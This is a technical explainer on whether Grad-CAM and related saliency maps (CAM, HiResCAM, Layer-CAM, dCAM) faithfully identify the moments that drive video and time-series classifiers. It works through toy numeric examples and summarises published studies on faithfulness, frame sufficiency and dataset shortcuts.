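# Grad-CAM for video and time-series classifiers: do the highlighted moments drive the decision?

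## What would it mean for highlighted frames to be the ones a classifier used?

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for showing which parts of an input support a neural network's classification. It was introduced in 2017 for still images. Given a photograph and the label "dog", it produces a heatmap that is bright over the regions that support that label. Researchers have since applied it to video, audio and sensor recordings. For these inputs, the heatmap also has a time axis, and averaging over the other axes gives a curve with one value per moment. People who build or check classifiers often read the peaks of that curve as the moments the classifier relied on.

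Two tennis clips show why that reading needs care. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to a Video Swin Transformer, a network trained to recognize 400 human actions in short videos, to find the regions supporting "playing tennis". In one clip, Grad-CAM highlighted the moving rackets. In the other, it highlighted the court but not the players. They count the racket map as correct and the court map as a limitation of the method.

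The court map has two possible explanations. The network may have recognised tennis by the court, in which case the map is accurate but the network relies on a questionable cue. Or it may have used the players, in which case the map is wrong. The map would look the same either way, so inspecting it can't show which explanation is correct. The racket map could also be wrong, even though it looks right. Saha and colleagues did not test whether the network used the court. They measured how strongly the concepts "person", "tennis racket" and "sports ball" bear on its output, but did not include the court.

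It would be unsurprising if the classifier relied on the court. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested classifiers on videos that paste a person performing one action onto the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Slow-Only, a convolutional video classifier, named the background's action in 26.24% of these videos and the person's action in only 11.71%. People, by contrast, recognise actions better from the body. In an experiment reported in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025), viewers recognised the action in 94% of videos that showed only the body and in 76% of those that showed only the background. A map that ignores the players therefore looks like a mistake to a human viewer, but that impression comes from how people recognise tennis and is not evidence about the network.

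### From clip to curve

A video classifier receives a *clip*, a fixed-length sequence of frames. Its layers turn the clip into *feature maps*. Each feature map is the output of one channel, a grid of numbers over space, time or both, with high values where the channel responds strongly. The network uses its last features to compute a *logit*, or raw score, for every class, then converts the logits into probabilities. The *gradient* of a logit with respect to some quantity, such as a pixel or a feature-map value, is the rate at which the logit would change if that quantity changed slightly.

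A *saliency map* gives each part of an input an importance score for one decision. Grad-CAM computes this map from feature maps and gradients. Reducing the map to one score per *time step* (a video frame or signal sample) gives the *time profile*, a curve whose peaks people read as the decisive moments.

The meaning of a single frame's score depends on where the network combines information from different frames. The simplest design runs an image network on each frame separately and averages the features. Temporal Segment Networks work this way and need little computation, but *An Effective End-to-End Solution for Multimodal Action Recognition* (2025) notes that they are weak on complex relations over time. If only a linear layer follows the average, the logit is a sum with one term per frame (plus a constant), and shuffling the frames would not change it.

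Other designs mix the frames earlier:

- A 3D convolutional network slides its filters across space and time together, so each feature already blends several neighbouring frames.
- A recurrent network, often a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer on top of per-frame image features, reads the frames in order and updates a memory at each one. *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) points out that this sequential processing makes such models hard to scale.
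- A transformer cuts the clip into patches and, through self-attention, computes each patch's features from those of other patches, including distant ones.
- A state-space model such as VideoMamba carries a running state of fixed size through the sequence, with coefficients that depend on the input and control how much of the past to keep. As Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, explain, a transformer's attention matrices display the exchange between patches explicitly, whereas in a state-space model the exchange stays implicit in the running state.

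In these four designs, "the contribution of frame 12" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to unmix the frames.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and *plausible* to the extent that it matches what a person would expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to video. They warn that high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

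Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because they would distrust predictions whose maps looked strange. But they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model decides would not need the explanation.

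That conclusion applies to one of the most common ways of grading saliency maps, the *localisation score*, which measures how much a map overlaps with the regions or moments that people have marked. One version checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside an annotator's box. Another divides the area shared by the map and the box by the total area they cover. For a time profile, the annotator might mark the frames of a tennis serve, and the score would depend on how much of the curve's height falls within them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that such scores conflate plausibility with faithfulness. If a network recognises tennis by the court, a faithful map will score badly against boxes drawn around the players, while a method that highlights people in every video will score well whatever the network does. A localisation score is evidence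 of faithfulness only when there is independent reason to think that the network uses the marked region.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any heatmap simplifies the computation it explains, so it will mislead on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think that continuing to refute methods by counterexample is unproductive. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful. For Grad-CAM on video, the question becomes how often its peaks match what the network used, and for which kinds of network and clip.

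### Three senses of "used"

The definition of faithfulness leans on the phrase "what the output depends on", and that phrase is ambiguous. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, separate several things that saliency methods for text measure. Applied to frames, their distinctions give three senses in which a classifier might have used a moment:

1. *Sensitivity.* A slight change to the frame would change the score. The gradient measures this.
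2. *Share.* The frame accounts for part of the score. This requires a reference clip, for instance a blank one, and a rule for dividing the difference between the two scores among the frames.
3. *Removal.* Taking the frame away changes the decision.

A toy detector shows how they can differ. It receives two frames, each with some evidence for a forgery. Its score is the total evidence, capped at 1, and it reports a forgery when the score exceeds 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a single-input version of this example. The reference is a clip with no evidence in either frame. The shares below come from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the reference to the actual input and multiplies the average by the change in the input.

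| Clip | Evidence in frames 1 and 2 | Score | Gradient for frames 1 and 2 | Share of frames 1 and 2 | Score without frame 1 | Score without frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In clip A, frame 1 supplies all the evidence and removing it changes the decision, but its gradient is zero because the score has already reached the cap. In clip B, both frames have the same gradient even though frame 2 is empty, because adding a little evidence to frame 2 would raise the score. In clip C, the two frames share the credit equally, but the gradient is zero for both and removing either one changes nothing.

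The same problem arises without a hard cap. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a smooth score, 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from a reference of 0 to 1 increases the score by about 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Layers inside real networks flatten out in similar ways, so a small gradient is weak evidence that a moment did not matter.

Grad-CAM fits none of the three senses exactly. It combines gradients with the values in the feature maps, which brings it closer to a share than a gradient alone, but in Sarpong and Commey's comparison its scores are not guaranteed to add up to the difference from a reference. People who call a Grad-CAM peak "the frames the model used" usually don't say which sense they mean, and evidence for one sense may not support another.

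### Necessary frames and sufficient frames

In clip C, removing frames one at a time makes both look irrelevant, even though the detector depends on the pair. Testing sets of frames addresses this problem. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity for sets of features in any model. A set is *sufficient* if keeping only that set, and filling in the rest from some reference distribution, leaves the output within a small tolerance of the original. A set is *necessary* if removing it brings the output within that tolerance of the model's output when all features come from the reference. In clip C, each frame is sufficient but not necessary on its own, and the pair is both sufficient and necessary.

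A time profile cannot show this. Suppose a different detector's score stays at zero until the total evidence passes 3, then rises one for one. It also scores 1 on clip C, and because it treats the two frames alike, each again receives a share of 0.5. But removing either frame drops the score to zero. The two detectors have identical time profiles on this clip, even though this one needs both frames and the earlier one needs only one.

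Video classifiers behave like the detector that needs only one frame. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, searched for small sets of frames that preserve a prediction on their own. A set qualifies if masking every other frame lowers the probability of the predicted class by no more than a chosen fraction. The search masks frames one at a time, always choosing the frame whose masking lowers that probability least, and then rebuilds a set from the frames masked last. For a video of the action "approaching something with your camera", two frames were enough, one showing the object far away and the other showing it closer up.

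After finding one such set, the procedure masks it and searches the remaining frames, repeating this until those frames no longer support the decision. Many videos yielded several sets with no frame in common. If the remaining frames still support the decision after a set is masked, that set was sufficient but not necessary. This is likely in video because neighbouring frames are often near-duplicates. Two saliency methods could therefore highlight entirely different frames of the same clip, with either selection sufficient for the decision.

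Adding more of the original input to a sufficient set can change the classification. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give an example in which a small patch of a photograph is enough for a network to classify it as a ladybug, a few more pixels from the same photograph change the classification to a newt, and the whole photograph is again classified as a ladybug. So whether a set of frames suffices depends on what replaces the missing ones. Wijayasingha fills each gap with a copy of the nearest earlier frame that remains, but a grey frame or noise could give a different result.

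### Why an auditor needs to know

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset for reasons unconnected with the task, and some shortcuts sit at a particular moment. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found one in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech. The genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. A small network that received only the duration of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. (The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent; guessing gives 50%.)

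That result proves that detectors could use the cue, but not that any particular detector does. To test this, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM detector on the original audio and trimmed the silences from the test recordings only. Its error rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. Newer detectors have the same problem. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model. Trimming only the test audio raised the error by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found the opposite cue in two widely used audio-video deepfake datasets, where the fakes open with a very brief silence that alone separates them from real videos almost perfectly.

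An auditor would want a time profile to reveal such a shortcut without having to retrain the model or happen to suspect silence. Plausibility is a poor guide because shortcuts tend to occur where nobody expects evidence. It also matters whether the silence is necessary or sufficient. If a detector needs an opening silence to recognise genuine speech, it will reject genuine recordings that lack one. If the silence is sufficient but not necessary, trimming it may change nothing because the detector can use other evidence, but a forger could still get a fake accepted by adding silence.

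Saliency maps may not reliably reveal shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in training data so that they knew which models relied on them. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know in advance what to look for, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency-type methods also sometimes highlighted an artefact in models that did not rely on it. A map that highlights a tennis court therefore doesn't prove that the network used the court, and a map that highlights only the rackets doesn't rule it out.

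## How is Grad-CAM computed over time?

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), an older and simpler method that works only for networks whose last stage has a particular form. On those networks, the two methods' maps differ only by a constant factor and Grad-CAM's removal of negative values.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised CAM for image networks that end in two simple operations. The first, global average pooling, replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average. The second is a linear layer, which multiplies each average by a learned weight for the class and adds up the results. Write Aₖ for the feature map of channel k, wₖ for its class weight and s for the logit:

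s = Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aₖ)

The order of these steps doesn't matter. One can weight and add the channels first, separately at each position (i, j), and average over positions afterwards. The intermediate result is the class activation map:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The map is as coarse as the last feature maps, so Zhou and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolation.

Many networks don't end this way. To use CAM on three well-known image networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers with average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the altered networks further. In most cases, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. The map also explains the altered network, which is a drawback for anyone auditing the original.

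Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, carried CAM over to signals. Their network has three convolutional blocks, with filters that span 8, 5 and 3 time steps, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. The feature maps have only a time axis, so the formula becomes

M(t) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t)

and the map is already a time profile. The filters advance one step at a time and nothing before the final average shortens the series, so the curve needs no enlarging. For networks that do shorten it, Wang and colleagues stretch the curve back to the input's length. On a benchmark of simple artificial shapes, they found that the curve for one class was high where the signal dropped sharply, and the curve for another was high over a long plateau in the middle.

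Each class has its own weights, so each recording has one curve per class. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) notes that the usual curve uses the weights of the predicted class, which may not be the true class. When the classifier is wrong, the curve therefore shows support for the wrong class.

### From class weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, whose conference version followed in 2017, replaced the learned class weights with gradients. Gradients exist for any differentiable network, so Grad-CAM needs no change of architecture and no retraining. For an image it works as follows:

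1. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and record its feature maps Aₖ.
2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every value in those feature maps.
3. Average the gradients of each channel over all Z positions, which gives one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the channels: Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j).
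5. Set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the input.

In a small example network, the last layer has two channels and four time steps, with no spatial axes, and the logit is 3 × mean(A₁) + 1 × mean(A₂). For one clip, the feature maps are A₁ = (4, 0, 0, 0) and A₂ = (0, 0, 2, 2). Both means are 1, so the logit is 4.

Raising any one value of A₁ by 1 raises the mean of A₁ by a quarter and the logit by 0.75. The gradient is therefore 0.75 at every step of channel 1 and, by the same reasoning, 0.25 at every step of channel 2. Averaging the gradients over time leaves these values unchanged, so the channel weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

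| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 × A₁ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 × A₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM map | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Step 1 scores six times as high as step 3 because its feature value is twice as large and its channel's weight is three times as large. CAM would use the class weights 3 and 1 directly and give (12, 0, 2, 2), the same curve at four times the height. The Grad-CAM values add up to the logit in this very simple network, but not in general.

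### Layer, ReLU and score

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because later layers respond to higher-level content, such as parts of objects, but still retain information about position. Their maps became progressively worse at locating objects when computed from earlier layers.

Grad-CAM's developers added the ReLU to keep only features that support the chosen class, since negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, leaving it out raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a large effect, but localisation error is a poor measure of faithfulness. Their comparison with occlusion is more relevant. They masked patches of a photograph and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254,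 which is weak but higher than CAM's 0.208.

In a time profile, ReLU sets moments that counted against the class to zero, so they look the same as moments that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that recovers these moments by reversing the sign of the gradients. This variant is useful for a forgery detector with a single output for "fake". If the detector classifies a video as genuine, the ordinary map shows whatever weak evidence of forgery it found, and only the reversed map shows the evidence that the video is genuine.

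Step 2 uses the logit rather than the probability because a probability close to 1 has almost no gradient, like the capped score of the toy forgery detector. Grad-CAM can also use scores other than a class logit. In *On the Effectiveness of Task Granularity for Transfer Learning*, Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018) computed a separate set of video maps for each word of a caption their network produced. For the word "up" in a clip of someone pretending to pick up a mouse, the maps highlighted the hand's motion at the beginning and end.

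### One weight per clip or one per time step

Selvaraju and colleagues left video for future work. A video's feature maps also have a time axis, Aₖ(i, j, t), so a channel can have one weight for the whole clip or a separate weight at each time step. Researchers have used both methods and called each one Grad-CAM.

Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2023), in *On Transferability of Driver Observation Models from Simulated to Real Environments*, average the gradients over space and time together. With n positions in total, each channel gets a single weight:

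αₖ = (1/n) Σᵢⱼₜ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j, t)

M(i, j, t) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j, t) )

Their classifier was I3D, a 3D convolutional network trained on simulator recordings to recognise drivers' activities. Its accuracy fell from 85.7% on simulator footage to 46.6% in a real self-driving car, and they used Grad-CAM maps to look for reasons. In one correctly classified clip of a driver talking on the phone, the map highlighted the area around the wrist rather than the hand, so they inferred that the network relied on the wrist's position. They averaged the maps over time before displaying them, so the pictures show which regions were highlighted but not at which moments.

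Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, average over space only. Each channel then has a separate weight at every time step, with Z now the number of positions in one frame of the feature map:

αₖ(t) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j, t)

M(i, j, t) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ(t) Aₖ(i, j, t) )

They applied this to the last convolutional module of I3D and the last recurrent layer of a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory keeps the layout of the image. A later section describes the experiments. The standard I3D shortens the time axis to an eighth, which would leave two positions for a 16-frame clip. Before training, they changed two of its layers to take smaller steps through time, which kept eight positions.

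In the four-step example, both formulas give the same map because each channel's gradient is the same at every step. This is true of any network that averages its last features over time and then applies a linear layer. The maps differ when the gradient changes over time, as it can in a recurrent network where a late frame affects the output more directly than an early one. The phrase "applied Grad-CAM to video" is therefore not enough to specify how a curve was computed. Mahdisoltani and colleagues, for example, mention extending the method to video but give no formula.

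The dashcam study by Karim, Li and Qin (2020), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, also averages over space only, but it explains something different. Their network extracts features from each frame separately, passes them to a recurrent layer, and outputs a new accident score at every frame. Writing s(t) for the score at frame t, the weights are

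αₖ(t) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s(t)/∂Aₖ(i, j, t)

The map for frame 30 thus explains the score at frame 30 using only that frame's features. The recurrent layer also carries information from earlier frames into that score, but the formula leaves out their contribution. A five-second video has 50 frames, so it has 50 maps, each for a different score. A curve made from these maps would show how strongly each frame supported its own score. Finding out which frames led to an alarm would require taking the gradient of the score at the alarm frame with respect to the features of all earlier frames.

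### Reducing the map to a curve

To turn a video map into a time profile, someone must choose how to reduce each frame to a single number, usually its mean or its maximum, and the choice can move the peak. Suppose the map has four positions per frame:

| | Map values | Mean | Maximum | Mean after dividing the frame by its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
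| Frame B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Frame C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The curve of maxima peaks at frame A, where one small region has a very high value, and the curve of means peaks at frame B. Neither is wrong, since the mean favours evidence spread over much of the picture and the maximum favours strong evidence at one spot, such as a racket or a distorted mouth.

A frame's score also depends on whether the ReLU comes before or after this reduction. If half the positions in a frame have the value 4 and the other half −4, applying the ReLU first gives a mean of 2, whereas averaging first gives 0. The video formulas above apply the ReLU first, so a frame with mixed evidence can get a high score even if its positive and negative parts cancel out in the logit.

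The last column of the table shows a more serious error. Programs commonly rescale a heatmap for display so that its brightest point is 1. This is harmless for a single image. But if a program written for images processes a video one frame at a time, it divides each frame by its own maximum, and the frames can no longer be compared. Every frame with any heat then has a maximum of 1, so the curve of maxima is flat. The curve of means measures how evenly the heat is spread within each frame. Frame C, which has almost no heat, ties for the highest score, and frame A comes last. In the four-step example, which has one value per step, the map (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5) would become (1, 0, 1, 1).

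Dividing the whole clip by its single highest value avoids this. The example becomes (1, 0, 0.17, 0.17), and step 1 keeps its sixfold lead, but the curve can no longer be compared with curves from other clips. If every feature value in the example were a tenth as large, the logit would be 0.4 instead of 4, and the normalised curve would look the same. Only the unnormalised values distinguish a faint profile from a strong one.

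### Saliency Tubes and Layer-CAM

Two related methods differ from Grad-CAM mainly in the weights. Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Tubes*, apply the idea of CAM to 3D convolutional networks. They use no gradients. They take the weights that connect the last feature maps to the chosen class, discard every channel whose weight is below a threshold τ, and add up the rest:

M(i, j, t) = Σ wₖ Aₖ(i, j, t), over the channels with wₖ ≥ τ

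They then enlarge the result in space and time with smooth curves called splines. The threshold keeps the picture simple when a network has thousands of channels, but it can remove real contributions. In the four-step example, the class weights are 3 and 1, so τ = 2 keeps only channel 1 and the map is (12, 0, 0, 0). This map omits steps 3 and 4, although they supply a quarter of the logit.

Stergiou and colleagues used the method to compare two kinds of network on a kitchen clip of someone stirring, mostly in the middle of the clip. The maps for a Temporal Segment Network, which processes each frame separately, showed activity in every frame. The maps for a 3D network showed activity only in frames with movement. They concluded that 3D convolutions learn from motion. That may well be right, but their evidence is how the maps look. They did not test whether the 3D network would make the same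 prediction without the frames that its map left dark.

Layer-CAM goes the other way and averages nothing. Every position in the feature map has its own weight, which is the gradient at that position with negative values set to zero:

M(i, j, t) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j, t)) · Aₖ(i, j, t) )

| Method | Weight given to channel k | What the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | learned class weight | channel |
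| Saliency Tubes | learned class weight, if at least τ | channel |
| Grad-CAM, as in Morales-Alvarez and colleagues | gradient averaged over space and time | channel, clip |
| Grad-CAM, as in Mänttäri and colleagues | gradient averaged over space | channel, clip, time step |
| Layer-CAM | positive part of the local gradient | channel, clip, time step, position in the frame |

Layer-CAM again gives (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5) on the four-step example. The gradients are positive and constant over time, so averaging them makes no difference.

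### Which sensor mattered?

In an ordinary convolutional network for recordings from several sensors, each filter in the first layer covers all the sensors at once and adds up their signals, so feature values from that layer onward correspond to a time but not to a particular sensor. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), a review of the field, describes CAM's output as a univariate series, with one weighted sum of the filters' outputs at each time step. Grad-CAM at the same layer can't distinguish between sensors either. When *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* applies CAM to skeleton recordings of rehabilitation exercises, each score belongs to the patient's whole pose at that moment, and the curve can't distinguish the elbow's contribution from the knee's.

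*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) uses sensor recordings of two badminton strokes, the smash and the clear, to illustrate the problem. CAM highlights a window of time across all the sensors, so it shows roughly when the strokes differ but not which part of the movement differs.

A simple way to give the map a row for each sensor is to slide every filter along one sensor at a time, so that the feature maps also have a row for each sensor. But no filter then combines data from two sensors, so the network cannot detect a relation between them, such as one signal rising while another falls. Boniol and colleagues also discuss an earlier design that processes the sensors separately at first and merges them in a second block. They found that it still failed to identify features that depend on several sensors and was about as accurate as the simpler design.

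Boniol and colleagues' own method, dCAM (dimension-wise class activation map), gives the first layer all the sensors together in several different orders, so its filters can still pick up relations between them. The method then combines class activation maps from many of these arrangements, using the different orders to work out which sensor the high scores belong to. The result is a score for every sensor at every time step. They report that, on synthetic and real data, dCAM identified the relevant sensors and moments more accurately than the other CAM-based methods.

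The network needs only one round of training, but it must have the rearranged input layer from the start. dCAM is therefore an option when designing a classifier, but auditing a finished one would require training a new network, and the maps would explain that new network, not the original.

### Video transformers

A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but its output can be arranged in the same form. VideoMAE-B/16, a widely used video transformer, takes 16 frames and cuts them into blocks of two frames by 16 × 16 pixels. For frames of 224 × 224 pixels, this makes a grid of 8 × 14 × 14 blocks. Each layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, for every block. Arranging the tokens on the grid gives 768 "channels" with two spatial axes and a time axis, so the Grad-CAM formulas still apply. The time profile has eight values, one for each pair of frames.

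In some transformers, Grad-CAM has to use a point before the output of the last layer. These networks add an extra token that belongs to no block and compute the logits from this token alone. The other tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the logits, so their gradients are zero and a map computed from them would be blank.

*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains video classifiers through recurring patterns of motion, objects and scenes. It uses Grad-CAM maps only to show where in a video one of these patterns appears, and computes the explanations themselves by other means. The maps come from a normalisation layer in the tenth of twelve blocks for VideoMAE-B/16, and from the corresponding layer in the block numbered 38 for InternVideo2, a larger transformer. Lee, Hong and colleagues list as one limitation that the highlighted regions are approximate. They also object to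 heatmaps in general because a bright region containing a footballer and a ball doesn't reveal whether the network relied on the kick, the path of the ball or the mere presence of both. A peak in a time profile has the same ambiguity.

Normalising transformer features also changes what their signs mean. In most convolutional networks, the features have passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative, and zero means that the channel detected nothing. A positive product of weight and feature then means that something the channel detected supports the class. Normalised tokens can be negative, so two negative values can also give a positive product, and zero no longer means that something is absent. A high score on a transformer's map still means that the features and the averaged gradients agree in sign, but it is harder to interpret as evidence for the class at that point.

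## When does Grad-CAM credit the wrong time step?

In many networks, the final layers are such that the Grad-CAM map, before the ReLU, shows exactly how much each position in the chosen layer contributes to the logit. Most of the method's known errors come from applying it where this doesn't hold.

### Average pooling and a linear layer

Suppose the chosen layer feeds global average pooling, and the averages feed a linear layer with class weights wₖ and a constant b, the bias. With T time steps and no spatial axes, the logit is

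s = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/T) Σₜ Aₖ(t)

Raising any one value Aₖ(t) by 1 raises the logit by wₖ/T, at every time step and whatever the other values are. The gradient is therefore the same throughout a channel, and averaging it over time loses nothing:

αₖ = wₖ/T

M(t) = Σₖ (wₖ/T) Aₖ(t)

Σₜ M(t) = Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aₖ) = s − b

The map's scores M(t) sum over all time steps to the logit minus the bias. Setting every feature at step t to zero at this layer lowers the logit by exactly M(t), and zeroing several steps lowers it by the sum of their scores. If the map also has spatial axes, the same holds for a frame when its score is the sum over all its positions.

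Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reaches the same case through game theory. A participant's Shapley value is its average contribution to a joint effort over all the orders in which the participants could join. Cai treats each position of the feature map as a participant and approximates the network as linear, using its slope at the actual input. Under that approximation, a position's Shapley value is gradient times feature, summed over the channels. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the logit is already linear in the features, so the approximation is exact and Grad-CAM gives the Shapley values.

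The guarantee covers features, though, and a feature at one time step also depends on neighbouring frames. Results on still images suggest how much can be lost between the layer and the input. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a test that blanks pixels in order of their Grad-CAM scores and tracks the classifier's output, where a lower average means a better ranking. The average was 0.486 for a ResNet, against 0.498 for a random order, and 0.544 for a DenseNet, against 0.508. Both kinds of network normally end in average pooling and a linear layer, so the guarantee should apply to them, but exactness at the layer did not produce a useful ranking of pixels. Blanked pixels make unnatural images, so these figures don't prove the maps wrong.

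### What averaging the gradient loses

A network that doesn't average over time can give each time step its own weight, for example by flattening its last feature maps into one long list and passing that to a fully connected layer. If there is one channel, with features (1, 3, 0, 0), weights (5, −1, −1, −1) and no bias, the logit is 5 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
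|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| True contribution to the logit | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM with one weight per clip | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.5 and multiplies every feature by that number. Its curve peaks at step 2, even though the feature there lowers the class logit. Zeroing that feature would raise the logit from 2 to 5, while zeroing the feature at step 1 would lower it to −3. The Grad-CAM values happen to add up to the logit in this example, so checking their sum wouldn't reveal the error.

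Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem. After averaging, each channel's part of the map must have the same shape as the feature map itself, or the inverted shape if the weight is negative. Later layers may amplify one position and reverse the sign of another, but a single weight per channel can't express that. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and features position by position and only then adds up the channels:

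M(t) = Σₖ (∂s/∂Aₖ(t)) · Aₖ(t)

If one fully connected layer follows the feature maps, each gradient is that layer's weight, and each product of gradient and activation is one of the terms the network sums to get the logit. HiResCAM therefore gives each time step's exact contribution to the logit, apart from the bias, with or without average pooling. In the example, it gives (5, −3, 0, 0).

To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. The distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees. The distances have no natural scale, so they show that Grad-CAM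 deviates from the true contributions, but not how often it would mislead a reader.

The same experiment shows why people may not notice. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with the outlines of the objects than HiResCAM maps did, at 31.8% against 29.1%. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers called Grad-CAM more focused and 13% HiResCAM. The less faithful map therefore looked more plausible. In selected chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had found lung abnormalities by looking at the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

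### A network that cannot see part of its input

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a more direct test. They modified VGG16, an image network with several fully connected layers, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the first of these layers to the bottom 9 of 14 rows of the last feature maps, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still learned ImageNet reasonably well, with the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

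They then made 100 composite images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part, and a further 100 with an image generator. They scored each map by dividing its magnitude (the square root of the summed squares) in the invisible part by its magnitude over the whole image. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated images. A uniform map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but it still highlighted animals the network had no access to. HiResCAM scored zero because the gradients in the disconnected rows are zero.

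For a time series, Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over time and uses that average as the channel's weight at every time step. If a classifier ignored the second half of its last feature maps, a channel that mattered in the first half would still have a nonzero average gradient, and Grad-CAM would apply that weight to the channel's activity in the second half too.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive even in a disconnected region, as long as the region isn't entirely black. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network. With random weights, the scores average zero before the ReLU, and the expected score is positive only because the ReLU removes the negative ones.

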